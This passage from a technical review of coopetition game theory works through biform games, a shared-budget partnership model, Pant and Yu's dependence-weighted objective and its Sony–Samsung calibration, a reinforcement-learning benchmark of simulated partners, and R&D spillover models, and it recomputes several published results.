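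Cappelli and Chatain (2021), in *Generalized Biform Games*, object that the confidence index uses only the two ends of a range. In their example, an operating-system maker, a hardware maker and an application developer can together create 3, but nothing if any of them is missing. Each could get anything from 0 to 3. Then a second hardware maker enters with an identical product. Competition leaves both hardware makers with nothing, so the operating-system maker only has to share with the developer. But its range is still 0 to 3, so with the same confidence index it values the two situations equally. Under the original method, it therefore has no reason to help the second hardware maker enter, although firms commonly bring in substitutes for a complementor's product.

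Their reply is to add the average over all the divisions in the core. A player's payoff becomes

*p* × (the least) + (1 − *p* − *q*) × (the average) + *q* × (the most),

where *p* measures its pessimism and *q* its optimism. The average for the operating-system maker rises from 1 to 1.5 when the second hardware maker enters. In the branded-ingredient game, the supplier's average rises from 5 to 6, so a supplier with no bias either way would buy the logo. In general it does so when *q* − *p* is below one half. Setting *p* + *q* = 1 removes the average and brings back the old threshold of 3/4.

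This seems a real improvement for comparing market structures. Cappelli and Chatain call the average "objective", which is too strong, because they calculate it by treating every division in the core as equally likely. The core doesn't imply that actual bargaining works that way, and they accept that other probabilities are possible.

They also extend the method to games with an empty core by replacing the core with weaker limits on what each player can get. In their example, three players can create 10 together, while the pairs can create 7, 6 and 8. The players' added values are 4, 2 and 3, which sum to 9, so each player gets its added value plus a third of the remaining 1. This gives every player a definite payoff, but each pair receives less than it could create on its own.

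The division is simpler to work out for some markets. *The Horizontal Scope of the Firm* (Chatain and Zemsky, 2007) identified a class of biform games between buyers and suppliers in which each supplier's share of the industry's surplus is its added value multiplied by its relative bargaining power, though applying this formula still requires an estimate of bargaining power.

### One budget for two purposes

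Chiambaretto and colleagues wanted a model in which every dollar a firm spends on the joint project is a dollar it can't spend on capturing value. There are *K* partners. Firm *i* has a budget *nᵢ*, invests *xᵢ* of it in the joint project and keeps the rest for activities that win it a larger share, such as developing special features for its own version of the product. The total created, *V*, is the sum of all the investments. Firm *i*'s profit is

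*Mᵢ* × *V* × (*nᵢ* − *xᵢ*) / (the total that all partners keep).

The last part works like a market share. *Mᵢ* is a fixed number that measures how good the firm is at capturing value compared with its partners, and the *M*s of all the partners sum to 1.

To find the equilibrium, let *s* be a firm's share of the total kept, *T*. If the firm moves a dollar from capturing to creating, *V* rises by 1 and the firm gains *s* of it. But its share falls by (1 − *s*)/*T*, so it loses that fraction of *V*. At the best split, the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *V*(1 − *s*)/*T*. Since *V* and *T* are the same for everyone, each of the *K* partners must have the same share, 1/*K*. With a combined budget of *N*, every partner therefore keeps *N*(*K* − 1)/*K*² and invests the rest. The total created is *N*/*K*, and firm *i* earns *Mᵢ* × *N*/*K*².

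With two equally skilled partners, *M* is 1/2 for each:

| Budgets of A and B | Each keeps | A invests | B invests | Total created | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 60 and 40 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 80 and 40 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 15 |

The richer firm invests more, both in dollars and as a fraction of its budget, but earns no more than its partner. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had found the same pattern in models of conflict and called it the "paradox of power". When A's budget rises from 60 to 80, B cuts its investment from 15 to 10 and spends the difference on defending its share, but B's profit still rises because A invests much more.

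Profits stop being equal when the budgets are very unequal. In a two-firm partnership, a firm with no more than a third of its partner's budget invests nothing in enlarging the total. If A has 90 and B has 10, B spends all 10 on securing a share, A spends about 22, and their profits are about 23 and 11.

The *M*s sum to 1 and so do the market shares, but multiplying each partner's *M* by its market share gives fractions that sum to less than 1, so part of the total is left unallocated. For example, the partners with budgets of 60 and 40 create 50 but receive only 25 between them. Setting every *M* to 1 solves this if the partners are equally skilled.

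The model also treats each budget as already committed. A put in another 20 and gained 2.5, which would be a bad investment if it could choose its budget. Chiambaretto and colleagues note that *V* could be multiplied by a constant to represent higher returns from joint work, and in an appendix they let firms choose their budgets. A firm then moves money into the partnership only until its last dollar would earn *M*/*K*² elsewhere, or 12.5 cents in the example.

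### When a partner joins or leaves

Chiambaretto and colleagues find that when a partner with a large budget leaves, the remaining partners cooperate more but earn less. Suppose three equally skilled partners have budgets of 60, 20 and 20. The two small firms invest nothing, while the large one keeps about 23 and invests about 37. If the large firm leaves, the other two each invest 10, half their budgets, because they can no longer rely on its contribution. But the total falls from about 37 to 20, and with *M* fixed at 1/3, each small firm's profit falls from about 3.9 to 3.3.

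This happens only if the departing firm is very large. When two equal partners remain, its budget must be more than 1.25 times their combined budget. If all three firms had started with 20, one firm's exit would have raised each remaining firm's profit from 2.2 to 3.3, because each would have had one fewer rival for the same total.

The result also depends on keeping *M* fixed, although by the model's definition *M* should rise from 1/3 to 1/2 when one of three equally skilled partners leaves. Each remaining firm's profit would then rise from 3.9 to 5 after the large partner's exit, and the exit would hurt them only if that partner's budget had been above 82.5. Managers can conclude little from this result unless they know whether the remaining firms would gain the departed partner's customers.

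Chiambaretto and colleagues appear to be mistaken in concluding that existing partners cooperate more when a firm with a small enough budget joins. Their formula gives every newcomer that small a negative investment. For example, if a firm with a budget of 4 joins two partners that have budgets of 20 each and had been investing 10 each, the formula gives investments of −5.8 for the newcomer and 10.2 for each partner. But the newcomer can't invest less than zero, and if it invests zero, each partner's best choice is about 9.3. The partners then cooperate less than before, because the newcomer competes for a share of the total without adding to it.

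### Which model fits which agreement

Two-stage models, including biform games, can contain a tension between creating value and capturing it. In the branded-ingredient game, the supplier foresees the bargaining and still shrinks the total by 1 to improve its share. Chiambaretto and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they argue that these models remove the tension because firms work backwards from a second stage whose outcome they can foresee. The original biform examples do lack a limited budget, though, so a firm that spends more on its bargaining position doesn't have to spend less on the joint product.

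The larger difference is in how the firms divide the total. In a biform game, they make their moves without a contract, then negotiate an agreement that a court will enforce. In the budget model, they sign no contract on investments or shares, and the division depends on how much of its budget each has kept. But the firms must know one another's budgets, which rivals have good reason to hide.

Biform games therefore suit supply contracts, patent licences and other deals that a few firms negotiate after they have invested. Henkel (2019), in *Hybrid games*, notes that firms usually negotiate freely when a deal is large and rare, while a shop posts its prices and lets consumers decide. The budget model is closer to the shop's situation, because the partners develop something together and then compete for customers without negotiating with them. Chiambaretto and colleagues use the example of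 S-LCD, the panel venture of Sony and Samsung. Some teams developed the panels jointly, while others worked on features to make one firm's televisions better than the other's.

S-LCD also shows the model's main weakness. In the model, a dollar from either partner adds the same amount to *V*, but Sony and Samsung partnered because one knew televisions and the other knew panels. Without this complementarity, they would have little reason to form a partnership. Chiambaretto and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results depend on this assumption, and suggest multiplying the partners' investments instead of adding them. Their other example is the satellite makers Astrium and Thales, who cooperated fully on the Yahsat programme while competing for other satellite business. The main decision there was how much money and engineering time to commit to the joint programme, so the appendix fits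 this case better than the main model does.

Many real agreements mix negotiation with open competition, and Henkel's hybrid games are designed to model them. The value of acting alone usually depends on what happens if the talks fail, for example a price war or a patent suit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of cooperative game theory, assumed that outsiders would then do their worst. In the Cournot example in the first section, B could flood the market with 120 units, which would reduce A's outside option to zero. Henkel instead uses the Nash equilibrium of the competition that would follow, which gives A 1,600. This threat is much more believable, because B would earn nothing by flooding the market. Tougher competition outside the partnership can therefore change the bargaining inside it. The method quickly gets complicated as the number of firms grows.

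Partners can also agree on a rule for dividing the total before they make their moves. Xiang, Luo and Yang (2025), in *The Allocation of Interests and The Maximization of Each Player's Benenfits*, model this with biform games that use the Shapley value or equal division in place of the core and the confidence index. They find that equal division encourages firms to cooperate but weakens each firm's incentive to contribute, and that some firms may drop out. Division by the Shapley value rewards contributions, but the firms can end up back at the non-cooperative outcome.

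Xiang and colleagues also conclude that partners who share the benefits equally must share the costs equally. Suppose either of two partners can spend 4 to add 6 to the total. If they split only the benefits, the firm that spends 4 gets back 3 and loses 1, so neither invests. If they also split the cost, each pays 2 and gets 3, so the investment goes ahead. This works only if the partners can verify what was spent.

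## How dependence between partners changes their choices

The models so far have mostly assumed that each firm tries to maximize its own profit. But a firm that can't reach its goals without its partner may also have reason to want the partner to do well. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2025) model this idea as a game. They calculate how much one firm's goals depend on another firm, then use the result as the weight the first firm gives to the other's profit.

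### The dependence coefficient

The calculation starts from a diagram in i*, a language that Yu developed for mapping which actors depend on which others, and for what. To find how much firm A depends on firm B, an analyst lists A's goals and gives each a weight for its importance. For each goal that A needs B to reach, the analyst also chooses a criticality between 0 and 1. The criticality is 1 if B is the only possible source and lower if A could go elsewhere, for example 1/2 if there are two equally good suppliers. The dependence coefficient is then

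*D* = (the sum of weight × criticality over the goals for which A needs B) / (the sum of the weights of all A's goals).

It is 0 if A doesn't need B for anything, and 1 if A needs B for everything and has no alternative. Pant and Yu work out an example with a software platform and a developer who makes an app for it:

| Goal | Weight | Criticality of the other firm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: access to the platform | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
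| Developer: being found by users | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Platform: a good range of apps | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The developer's weights sum to 1, so its dependence on the platform is 0.84. The platform's dependence on the developer is 0.05/0.5, or 0.10, because many other developers could replace this one.

The figure of 0.10 leaves out the platform's other goals. Pant and Yu give the range of apps a weight of only 0.5 because the platform has other sources of value, but they don't include those sources when they add up the weights. If the other goals had the remaining weight of 0.5, *D* would be 0.05. The difference hardly matters here, but it shows that *D* depends on which goals the analyst lists. The weights are also a matter of judgement. One method Pant and Yu suggest is to ask managers to divide 100 points among their goals.

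### A weight on the partner's profit

In the game, each firm *i* starts with an endowment *eᵢ* and invests *aᵢ* of it. Its profit is

*πᵢ* = *eᵢ* − *aᵢ* + *f*(*aᵢ*) + *αᵢ* × *γ* × √(*a*₁ × *a*₂).

The firm produces *f*(*aᵢ*) by itself and keeps all of it. The last term is the firm's share, *αᵢ*, of the value the two firms create together. That value is zero if either firm invests nothing, and *γ* sets its size. Before investing, the partners agree on shares based on their bargaining power.

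Each firm then chooses its investment to maximize

*Uᵢ* = *πᵢ* + *Dᵢⱼ* × *πⱼ*,

where *Dᵢⱼ* is firm *i*'s dependence on firm *j*. A firm with several partners adds a term for each of them. The solution is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, with *U* in place of profit.

Economists have long used objectives like this. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth weighted another person's utility by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". In 1973, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot applied a "coefficient of cooperation" to two competing firms. A manager who wants only to beat a rival, as in the version of the know-how game where each firm's payoff was its lead over the other, gives the rival's payoff a weight of −1. Pant and Yu added a method for calculating the weight from a list of goals.

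### Investment by two equal partners

Suppose two firms have equal shares and depend on each other equally. If one of them invests another dollar, it pays 1 and its own output rises by *f*′(*a*), the slope of *f*. When both firms invest the same amount, the extra dollar also adds *γ*/2 to the joint term. The firm receives half of that, *γ*/4. Its partner receives the other *γ*/4, which the firm values at *D* × *γ*/4. In equilibrium the last dollar is worth exactly what it costs, so

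*f*′(*a*) = 1 − *γ*(1 + *D*)/4.

For the S-LCD venture of Sony and Samsung, Pant and Yu prefer *f*(*a*) = 20 ln(1 + *a*) and *γ* = 0.65. Solving the equation with these values gives:

| | Each firm's investment | Each firm's profit, not counting its endowment |
|---|---|---|
| No joint term (*γ* = 0), any *D* | 19.0 | 40.9 |
| *D* = 0 | 22.9 | 48.0 |
| *D* = 0.7 | 26.6 | 48.4 |
| *D* = 1 | 28.6 | 48.5 |

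When *D* is 1, each firm maximizes the sum of the two profits, so 28.6 is also the joint optimum. Without dependence, each firm invests too little because it ignores the *γ*/4 that its last dollar brings to the other firm.

Moving from no dependence to full dependence raises investment by 25% but profit by only about 1%, because the last few dollars invested return little more than they cost. Nearly all of the gain from the partnership comes from the joint term, and the firms would get most of that gain even if each cared only about itself.

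### When more dependence raises investment

More dependence makes a firm invest more only if its investment benefits the partner. *D* multiplies the partner's profit, so it can affect the firm's choice only if that choice changes the partner's profit (an externality). Given what the partner does, a higher *D* raises the level of investment that is best for the firm if the externality is positive and lowers it if the externality is negative.

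In the Cournot example from the first section, the externality is negative because each extra unit A sells lowers the price B receives. If each firm gives the other's profit a weight of *D*, each makes 120/(3 + *D*) units. As *D* rises from 0 to 1, each firm's output falls from 40 units to the collusive level of 30. So the same concern for a partner's profit that increases investment in a joint factory can reduce competition for customers.

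The joint term is the only externality in Pant and Yu's profit formula, so when *γ* is 0, each firm invests 19 regardless of *D*. Yet Pant and Yu report that in a simulation with *γ* at 0, investment rose by 52% as *D* went from 0 to 0.9, and by 57% with a second form of the output function, *f*(*a*) = *a*^0.75. Their printed equations can't produce either figure. A single positive *γ* wouldn't explain both either, since the 52% rise would require a *γ* of about 1.08 and the 57% rise about 0.42.

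Pant and Yu's next simulation, which holds *D* at 0.3 and raises *γ* from 0 to 2, has a similar problem. They report that the total value created rose by 115% with the logarithmic form and 120% with the power form. The printed equations give a rise of about 129% for the logarithmic form, but for the power form they give a total about 73 times as large as before. The simulations must have used payoffs or settings that differ from the printed ones. Pant and Yu treat the similar results for the two forms as a sign that the model is robust, but the printed model isn't robust in this way.

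### The calibration to Sony and Samsung

Pant and Yu set the model's values for S-LCD from published accounts of the venture. Sony's need for panel manufacturing capacity has a weight of 0.5 and a criticality of 1, and its need for production expertise has a weight of 0.4 and a criticality of 0.9. Goals that didn't involve Samsung have the remaining weight of 0.1. Sony's dependence on Samsung is therefore 0.50 + 0.36 = 0.86. Samsung's dependence on Sony is 0.64, because it needed Sony's capital, its guaranteed purchases of panels and, to a lesser extent, its brand. Pant and Yu round these values down to 0.8 and 0.6 in their simulations, and give Samsung 55% of the joint term and Sony 45%.

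They then compare the investment in equilibrium with a baseline that has no joint term. The middle row of this table is not in their results, but follows from their equations when *D* is 0:

| | Logarithmic form, *γ* = 0.65 | Power form, *γ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No joint term | 19.0 | 0.32 |
| Joint term, no dependence | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| Joint term and dependence | 26.9 | 0.84 |
| Rise from first row to last | 41% | 166% |

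With the logarithmic form, investment rises by 7.9. About half of this, 3.9, would happen even if neither firm cared about the other's profit, because each receives a share of the joint term. Dependence accounts for the rest. The 41% rise therefore can't show that Sony and Samsung valued each other's profits, since a higher *γ* would produce the same rise without dependence.

Pant and Yu score how well each version matches the venture's history. The logarithmic form gets 58 points out of 60 and the power form gets 46. The difference comes mainly from the size of the rise, which they think would realistically be 15% to 50% for S-LCD. They take this range from accounts of how production increases after a joint venture begins. But growth in a factory's output over time is not the same as the difference in investment between a partnership with a joint term and one without.

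They also built the scoring scale, and its thresholds vary. In one place they count a rise of 20% to 100% as matching the record, while elsewhere they give the realistic range as 15% to 50% and start the penalty above 80%. They chose *γ* and the multiplier of 20 by looking for values that scored well, so the score of 58 measures fit to a target they had already seen. The comparison also depends on which *γ* is paired with each form. Under the printed equations, the power form with a *γ* of about 0.2 would give a rise of about 43%, which is inside both ranges.

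Pant and Yu ran over 22,000 simulated trials, varying the parameters and other settings. When they changed the parameters at random by up to 15%, the logarithmic form won all 2,000 trials. They report a Cohen's *d* (a standardized difference) of 9.87 and *p* < 0.001, though running more trials would make the *p*-value smaller still. These tests show that small changes in the parameters don't reverse the ranking on this scale. They don't show whether the model describes Sony and Samsung, because every trial reran the same equations and there was only one venture.

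Pant and Yu cite industry analyses suggesting that the venture created 30% to 40% more value than the firms would have created separately with similar investments. They say that the *γ* of 0.65 in their calibration implies 30% to 35% more value. At the equilibrium investment of 26.9, however, the firms' separate outputs sum to about 133 and the joint term adds 17.5, or 13%.

### If Sony had found another supplier

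Pant and Yu also use the model to estimate what would have happened if Sony had found a second source of panels. Samsung's criticality for panel capacity falls from 1 to 0.5, so Sony's dependence on Samsung falls from 0.86 to 0.61. This improves Sony's bargaining position and raises its share of the joint term from 45% to 51%. They report that Sony's investment rises from 22.9 to 25.3 and Samsung's falls from 22.9 to 21.4.

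Solving their equations with these values gives a different answer. Sony's investment falls from about 27.4 to 26.1, and Samsung's from about 26.6 to 26.2. Sony gives the joint term a weight equal to its own share plus *D* times Samsung's share. This weight was 0.45 + 0.86 × 0.55 = 0.92 before the change and is 0.51 + 0.61 × 0.49 = 0.81 after it. Sony's own share rises, but the weight it gives Samsung's share falls by more. The starting figure of 22.9 applies to two equal partners with no dependence, not to the calibrated case.

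Their practical advice still holds after the correction, because a second supplier would have raised Sony's profit by about 1.1 and lowered Samsung's by about 1.2. Sony's gain would have come from better terms, however, and the partnership as a whole would have invested less.

### Does needing a partner mean valuing its profit?

Sony needed Samsung to deliver panels, but that doesn't mean it wanted Samsung to make more money. If the panels would arrive on time anyway, another dollar of profit for Samsung did nothing for Sony's television business. Sony's share of the joint term already includes the value of successful joint production in its own profit. Adding *D* times Samsung's profit to Sony's own needs a separate justification, or it counts the benefits of the partnership twice.

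Giving weight to a partner's profit can be justified when that profit affects the firm's own profit later. A supplier close to bankruptcy may need money to keep delivering, and a profitable one may build a better factory. Suppose each extra dollar of Samsung's profit raised Sony's future profit by 20 cents. To maximize its own profit, Sony would then act as if *D* were 0.2, even if it depended on Samsung for every panel. The right weight is how much an extra dollar of the partner's profit adds to the firm's own, which a list of important goals doesn't show.

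Between rivals, the weight may even be negative. If Samsung spent the same extra dollar on advertising its own televisions, Sony might lose 30 cents. The net effect on Sony would be −10 cents, so Sony would be better off if Samsung earned less, provided Samsung kept supplying the panels. Coopetition is difficult because a firm can depend heavily on a partner while competing strongly with it, but *D* measures only the dependence.

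Pant and Yu reply that the weight reflects a firm's rational concern for its partner's profit, because it needs the partner to succeed, and not altruism or a taste for fairness. In their view, the weight changes when the firm finds another supplier or redesigns its product. This answers the objection that firms don't have feelings, but it equates the partner's success at a task with the partner's profit. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a later work about simulated partnerships, Pant and Yu (2026) add that one firm's welfare can depend on another's payoff through shared production, subsidies between them or exposure to the same risks.

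Ownership is a clearer case. Renault acquired 36.8% of Nissan, so it had a direct claim on that fraction of Nissan's profit. It would make sense for Renault to give Nissan's profit a weight of about 0.37, whether or not it could easily have replaced Nissan as a partner.

The objective also makes dependent firms easy to exploit. Pant and Yu don't solve for the investments in their platform example, but they give everything needed to do so: the power form, *γ* = 1.5, and bargaining power that gives the platform five-sixths of the joint term and the developer one-sixth. If neither firm cared about the other, the developer would invest 0.8 and gain about 0.4, while the platform would invest 2.1 and gain about 1.3. When the developer's dependence is 0.84 and the platform's is 0.10, each invests nearly 20. The platform gains about 14.3, while the developer loses about 5.5.

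The developer would have been better off investing nothing. It invests anyway because 84% of the platform's gain counts towards its objective, although it never receives that money. In the game, greater vulnerability makes a firm more generous, whereas a real developer with so little bargaining power would more likely look for a second platform, ask for a contract or invest less. Pant and Yu do recognize that unequal dependence makes opportunism possible, and they recommend contractual protection or alternative suppliers.

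Finally, the model leaves out competition for customers. The firms compete only over shares of the joint term, which they settle before investing, and neither firm's investment can take sales from the other. Suppose instead that each unit a firm invests in the venture also makes it a stronger rival and lowers its partner's payoff by 0.25. With equal partners and the logarithmic form, that unit raises the partner's payoff by only 0.1625 through the joint term, so the net effect on the partner is negative. Investment then falls from 22.9 to 20.6 as *D* rises from 0 to 1. The prediction that dependence encourages cooperation therefore relies on the absence of this kind of rivalry.

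Pant and Yu acknowledge other limits. The model assumes that firms can separate what each produced alone from what they produced together, which is harder in research than in manufacturing. It also assumes that everyone knows how much value the partnership can create, that firms keep their commitments, and that nothing changes over time. (Their later models add trust and reciprocity.) In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, they state that the model can't represent price cutting or sabotage.

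### Do learning agents cooperate more when they depend on each other?

Coopetition-Gym, which Pant and Yu described in May 2026, is a collection of 20 simulated partnerships for testing reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In each partnership, two to six agents repeatedly choose how much to contribute. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms with three kinds of reward: an agent's own payoff, its own payoff plus its partners' payoffs weighted by *D*, and the group's average payoff. The full set contains 25,708 training runs.

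Pant and Yu mainly compare total rewards, though this design could also show whether agents contribute more when their reward includes their partners' payoffs. For each algorithm and setting, they calculate the share of the reward under the *D*-weighted objective that is lost when agents train on their own payoffs alone. The median loss is 30.9% with fixed dependence, 24.2% with changing trust, 59.7% with team production and 29.2% with reciprocity.

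These percentages would be positive even if dependence had no effect on behaviour. Suppose two agents each earn 100 under both rewards, and *D* is 0.45. The *D*-weighted reward is 145, so 31% of it disappears when we stop counting the partner's payoff, although neither agent behaves differently. Pant and Yu also find that in team settings the percentage grows with the number of agents *n* roughly as 1 − 1/*n*. Adding the partners' payoffs to an agent's own would give exactly this pattern if all agents earned the same and *D* were 1.

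Including the partners' payoffs lowered the reward in 5 of 287 combinations of algorithm and setting, all 5 of which involved trust. The *D*-weighted objective must have changed what those agents learned for the worse. The type of algorithm that did best also differed between the own-payoff and *D*-weighted rewards in 11 of the 20 settings.

In Pant and Yu's team settings, one of the strongest algorithms settled at 35% to 45% of the maximum contribution under the *D*-weighted reward. They interpret this as cooperation where a simple analysis would predict free-riding. For a team of four, they put the self-interested contribution at 3.53 out of a possible 50, but their printed formulas give a much higher number. Team output is 25 × (total contribution)^0.7, each member gets a quarter of it, and each unit contributed costs 1. A self-interested member stops contributing when 25 × 0.7/4 × (total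 contribution)^−0.3 equals 1. The total is then about 137, or 34 each. That is 68% of the maximum, so 35% to 45% is no sign of extra cooperation in a four-member team.

The published results don't establish that learning agents cooperate more as *D* rises. A better test would raise *D* in steps, keep everything else the same, and record contributions and each agent's own payoff.

Even under the *D*-weighted reward, an agent may benefit from hurting its partner if its own gain is greater than *D* times the partner's loss. With Samsung's *D* of 0.64, for example, an action that reduced Sony's payoff by 10 would be worthwhile if Samsung gained more than 6.4. Pant and Yu ran 504 tests in which one agent abruptly reduced its contribution partway through, and it never gained at its partners' expense. When it reduced its contribution gradually near the end, it gained in 6 of the 20 settings, but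 by at most 0.41%. The agents followed fixed schedules, so the results describe the settings more than the behavior of a trained agent.

### Separate choices of cooperation and value capture

In the main Coopetition-Gym settings, an agent chooses only how much to cooperate, so it can't cooperate fully and also try hard to take a larger share. According to *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), a later report with the same main title as the 2025 one, a further series of models will let each firm choose separately how much to cooperate and how much to compete.

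Pant and Yu have tried a version of this in the S-LCD setting. Each firm chooses an investment and an appropriation level *p* between 0 and 1. A firm that raises *p* captures extra value at a rate *C*, but the shared value shrinks at a rate *L* that depends on the firms' average *p*.

By the rule about externalities, dependence should increase investment, because investment helps the partner, and reduce appropriation, because appropriation hurts the partner. With equal shares, a firm that raises *p* from 0 to 1 gains *C* for each unit of joint value and loses *L*/4 through its own share. Its partner also loses *L*/4. The firm therefore appropriates as much as it can if *C* is greater than *L*(1 + *D*)/4, and otherwise appropriates nothing.

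When *C* = 0.2 and *L* = 0.6, the threshold without dependence is 0.15, so both firms appropriate fully and together keep only 80% of the joint value. When *D* is 0.7, the threshold is 0.255, so neither firm appropriates anything and together they keep all of the joint value. Here dependence protects the joint value, an effect that a single measure of cooperation couldn't show.

Pant and Yu didn't test this prediction, because they varied *C* and *L* but not *D*. They trained two algorithms on 25 combinations of *C* and *L*, running each algorithm 30 times per combination. One algorithm appropriated more when *C* was higher and generally less when *L* was higher, as expected. At the lowest *L*, 0.3, its average appropriation was about 0.06 when *C* was 0.2 and about 0.42 when *C* was 0.4. The other algorithm appropriated nothing in most combinations, and it still usually appropriated nothing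 in the one combination where Pant and Yu made it explore more.

Under the printed single-period payoffs, both firms would appropriate fully in both of those cases. Appropriation may have been lower because bad behaviour reduces trust in this setting, or because the algorithms did not find the most profitable action. With the values Pant and Yu use for calibration (*C* = 0.4 and *L* = 0.6), appropriation by both firms increases the total by up to 20% of the joint value. To study value capture that only redistributes or destroys value, they would need to keep *C* at or below half of *L*.

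## Sharing research and data while competing for customers

Pant and Yu's model of dependence leaves out competition for customers. When two partners sell to the same people, one firm's research both hurts and helps the other. The research lowers the first firm's costs, and that firm then takes sales from its rival. But some of the results usually leak to the rival and lower its costs too. The part that benefits the rival without payment is called a spillover.

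### Research first, sales second

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, put both effects into a game between two firms, *i* and *j*:

1. Each firm chooses how much research to do. Research of *xᵢ* costs firm *i* γ*xᵢ*²/2, so twice the result costs four times as much.
2. Firm *i*'s unit cost falls from *A* to *A* − *xᵢ* − β*xⱼ*. The spillover rate β is between 0 (nothing leaks) and 1 (everything does).
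3. The firms compete in quantities, as in the Cournot model of the first section. The price is *a* − *b* × the total quantity.

We solve the game backwards. In the Cournot equilibrium, a firm sells 2/(3*b*) more for each unit by which its own cost falls, and 1/(3*b*) less for each unit by which its rival's cost falls. Firm *i* therefore sells

*qᵢ* = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*xᵢ* + (2β − 1)*xⱼ*] / (3*b*)

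and earns *b* × *qᵢ*² before paying for research. If the firms choose research separately, each expands it until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives

*x* = (2 − β)(*a* − *A*) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose research jointly but still compete for customers, each also counts the effect of its research on the other's sales. This adds 2β − 1 to 2 − β, making 1 + β, and research becomes

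*x* = (1 + β)(*a* − *A*) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

Joint choice therefore raises research only if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means that β must be above 1/2.

The reason is the term 2β − 1. Take *b* = 1, and suppose firm A does one more unit of research. If β is 0.2, B's cost falls by 0.2 while A's falls by 1, and B sells 0.2 less. If β is 0.8, B sells 0.2 more. Firms that choose together cut back in the first case, because part of what they spend only moves sales from one to the other. In the second case they expand, because each had been ignoring a benefit to its partner. (This is the rule about externalities from the previous section.)

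The table uses *a* = 19, *A* = 9, *b* = 1 and γ = 2:

| | Research per firm | Unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0 | 9.00 | 12.33 | 11.1 |
| **β = 0.2:** separate research | 2.63 | 5.84 | 10.23 | 12.3 |
| joint research | 1.59 | 7.10 | 11.06 | 13.2 |
| joint research and joint sales | 1.83 | 6.80 | 12.90 | 15.2 |
| **β = 0.8:** separate research | 1.75 | 5.84 | 10.23 | 16.2 |
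| joint research | 3.13 | 3.38 | 8.58 | 17.4 |
| joint research and joint sales | 3.78 | 2.19 | 10.60 | 21.0 |

Joint research raises the firms' profits in both cases, but it raises prices for customers when β is 0.2 and lowers them when β is 0.8. The firms would always earn even more if they also set their sales jointly, so such agreements carry a risk of price fixing.

The 1988 article wrongly ranked research under full collusion above separate research when spillovers are low (β at most 0.4). In an erratum, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) reversed this ranking, as the 2.63 and 1.83 in the table confirm. Full collusion produces more research than separate choice only when β is above about 0.41.

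Their ranking of quantities for high spillovers, which puts full collusion last, also has an exception. A condition in one of the article's footnotes implies that colluding firms can sell more than firms that do their research separately. In the example, this happens once β passes about 0.85, because the colluding firms do so much more research that their lower costs raise output more than their market power reduces it.

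### Research that the firms would rather avoid

When nothing leaks, the two firms in the example each do 2.86 units of research and earn 10.2. If neither did any research, each would earn 11.1. But a firm that stopped alone would earn less, because the first small amount of research costs almost nothing and wins some sales. Amir, Garcia and colleagues (2011) show in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels* that firms in this model face this prisoner's dilemma only when spillovers are low. In the example, the dilemma ends at a β of about 0.083. It can never occur above 0.20 if demand is large enough to keep both firms in the market.

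This dilemma benefits customers, who pay 10.43 instead of 12.33. Amir and colleagues prove that society as a whole is always better off when firms choose their research separately than when they do none, even if the firms are worse off.

It also explains why, in the example, the gain from choosing research jointly falls and then rises as spillovers increase. The gain per firm is 2.3 when β is 0, nothing when β is 1/2, and 3.7 when β is 1. Choosing jointly solves a free-rider problem when spillovers are high, but when they are low it lets firms escape a contest that benefited their customers. Amir and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should be less lenient toward joint research budgets in industries with low spillovers.

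### How the form of competition moves the threshold

The threshold of 1/2 applies only to identical products and quantity competition. *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) extended the model to differentiated products and price competition. Let *s* measure how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. When two firms choose their research levels jointly, they do more research if β is above *s*/2 under quantity competition, or above *s*/(2 − *s*²) under price competition.

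| Similarity *s* | Threshold for β, quantities | Threshold for β, prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| close to 1 | 0.50 | close to 1 |

Whether firms compete in quantities or prices hardly matters when their products differ a good deal, but it can reverse the effect of joint choice on research when the products are close substitutes. If *s* is 0.9 and 60% of each result leaks, joint choice raises research when the firms compete in quantities and lowers it when they compete in prices. Under price competition, firms pass most of a cost saving on to customers, so a firm's profit depends mainly on whether its costs are lower than its rival's.

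Both thresholds follow from a more general rule. A firm gains from a change in costs if its own cost falls by more than *r* times as much as its rival's, where *r* is *s*/2 or *s*/(2 − *s*²). When a firm's research cuts its own cost by 1, it cuts its rival's by β, so the rival gains if β is greater than *r*. The same rule also determines when a firm should pool its data.

A different objection comes from earlier work by Rabah Amir, which Amir and colleagues cite. It shows that spillover rates (β) above √2 − 1, or about 0.41, violate a plausible assumption about research. Suppose each of two firms pays for research of *x*, so each gets a cost cut of (1 + β)*x*. One laboratory with both budgets would produce a cut of about 1.41*x*. When β is above 0.41, each firm therefore gets a larger cut from two separate laboratories that leak to each other than from one shared laboratory with the same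 total budget, which is hard to believe if the separate laboratories often duplicate each other's work.

For identical products, joint choice raises research only when β is above 0.5, and that whole range lies inside this doubtful region. Hinloopen questions whether the criticism leads to fundamentally different results. The criticism also matters less for differentiated products, because under quantity competition the threshold is below 0.41 whenever *s* is below about 0.83.

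### Coordinating budgets and sharing results

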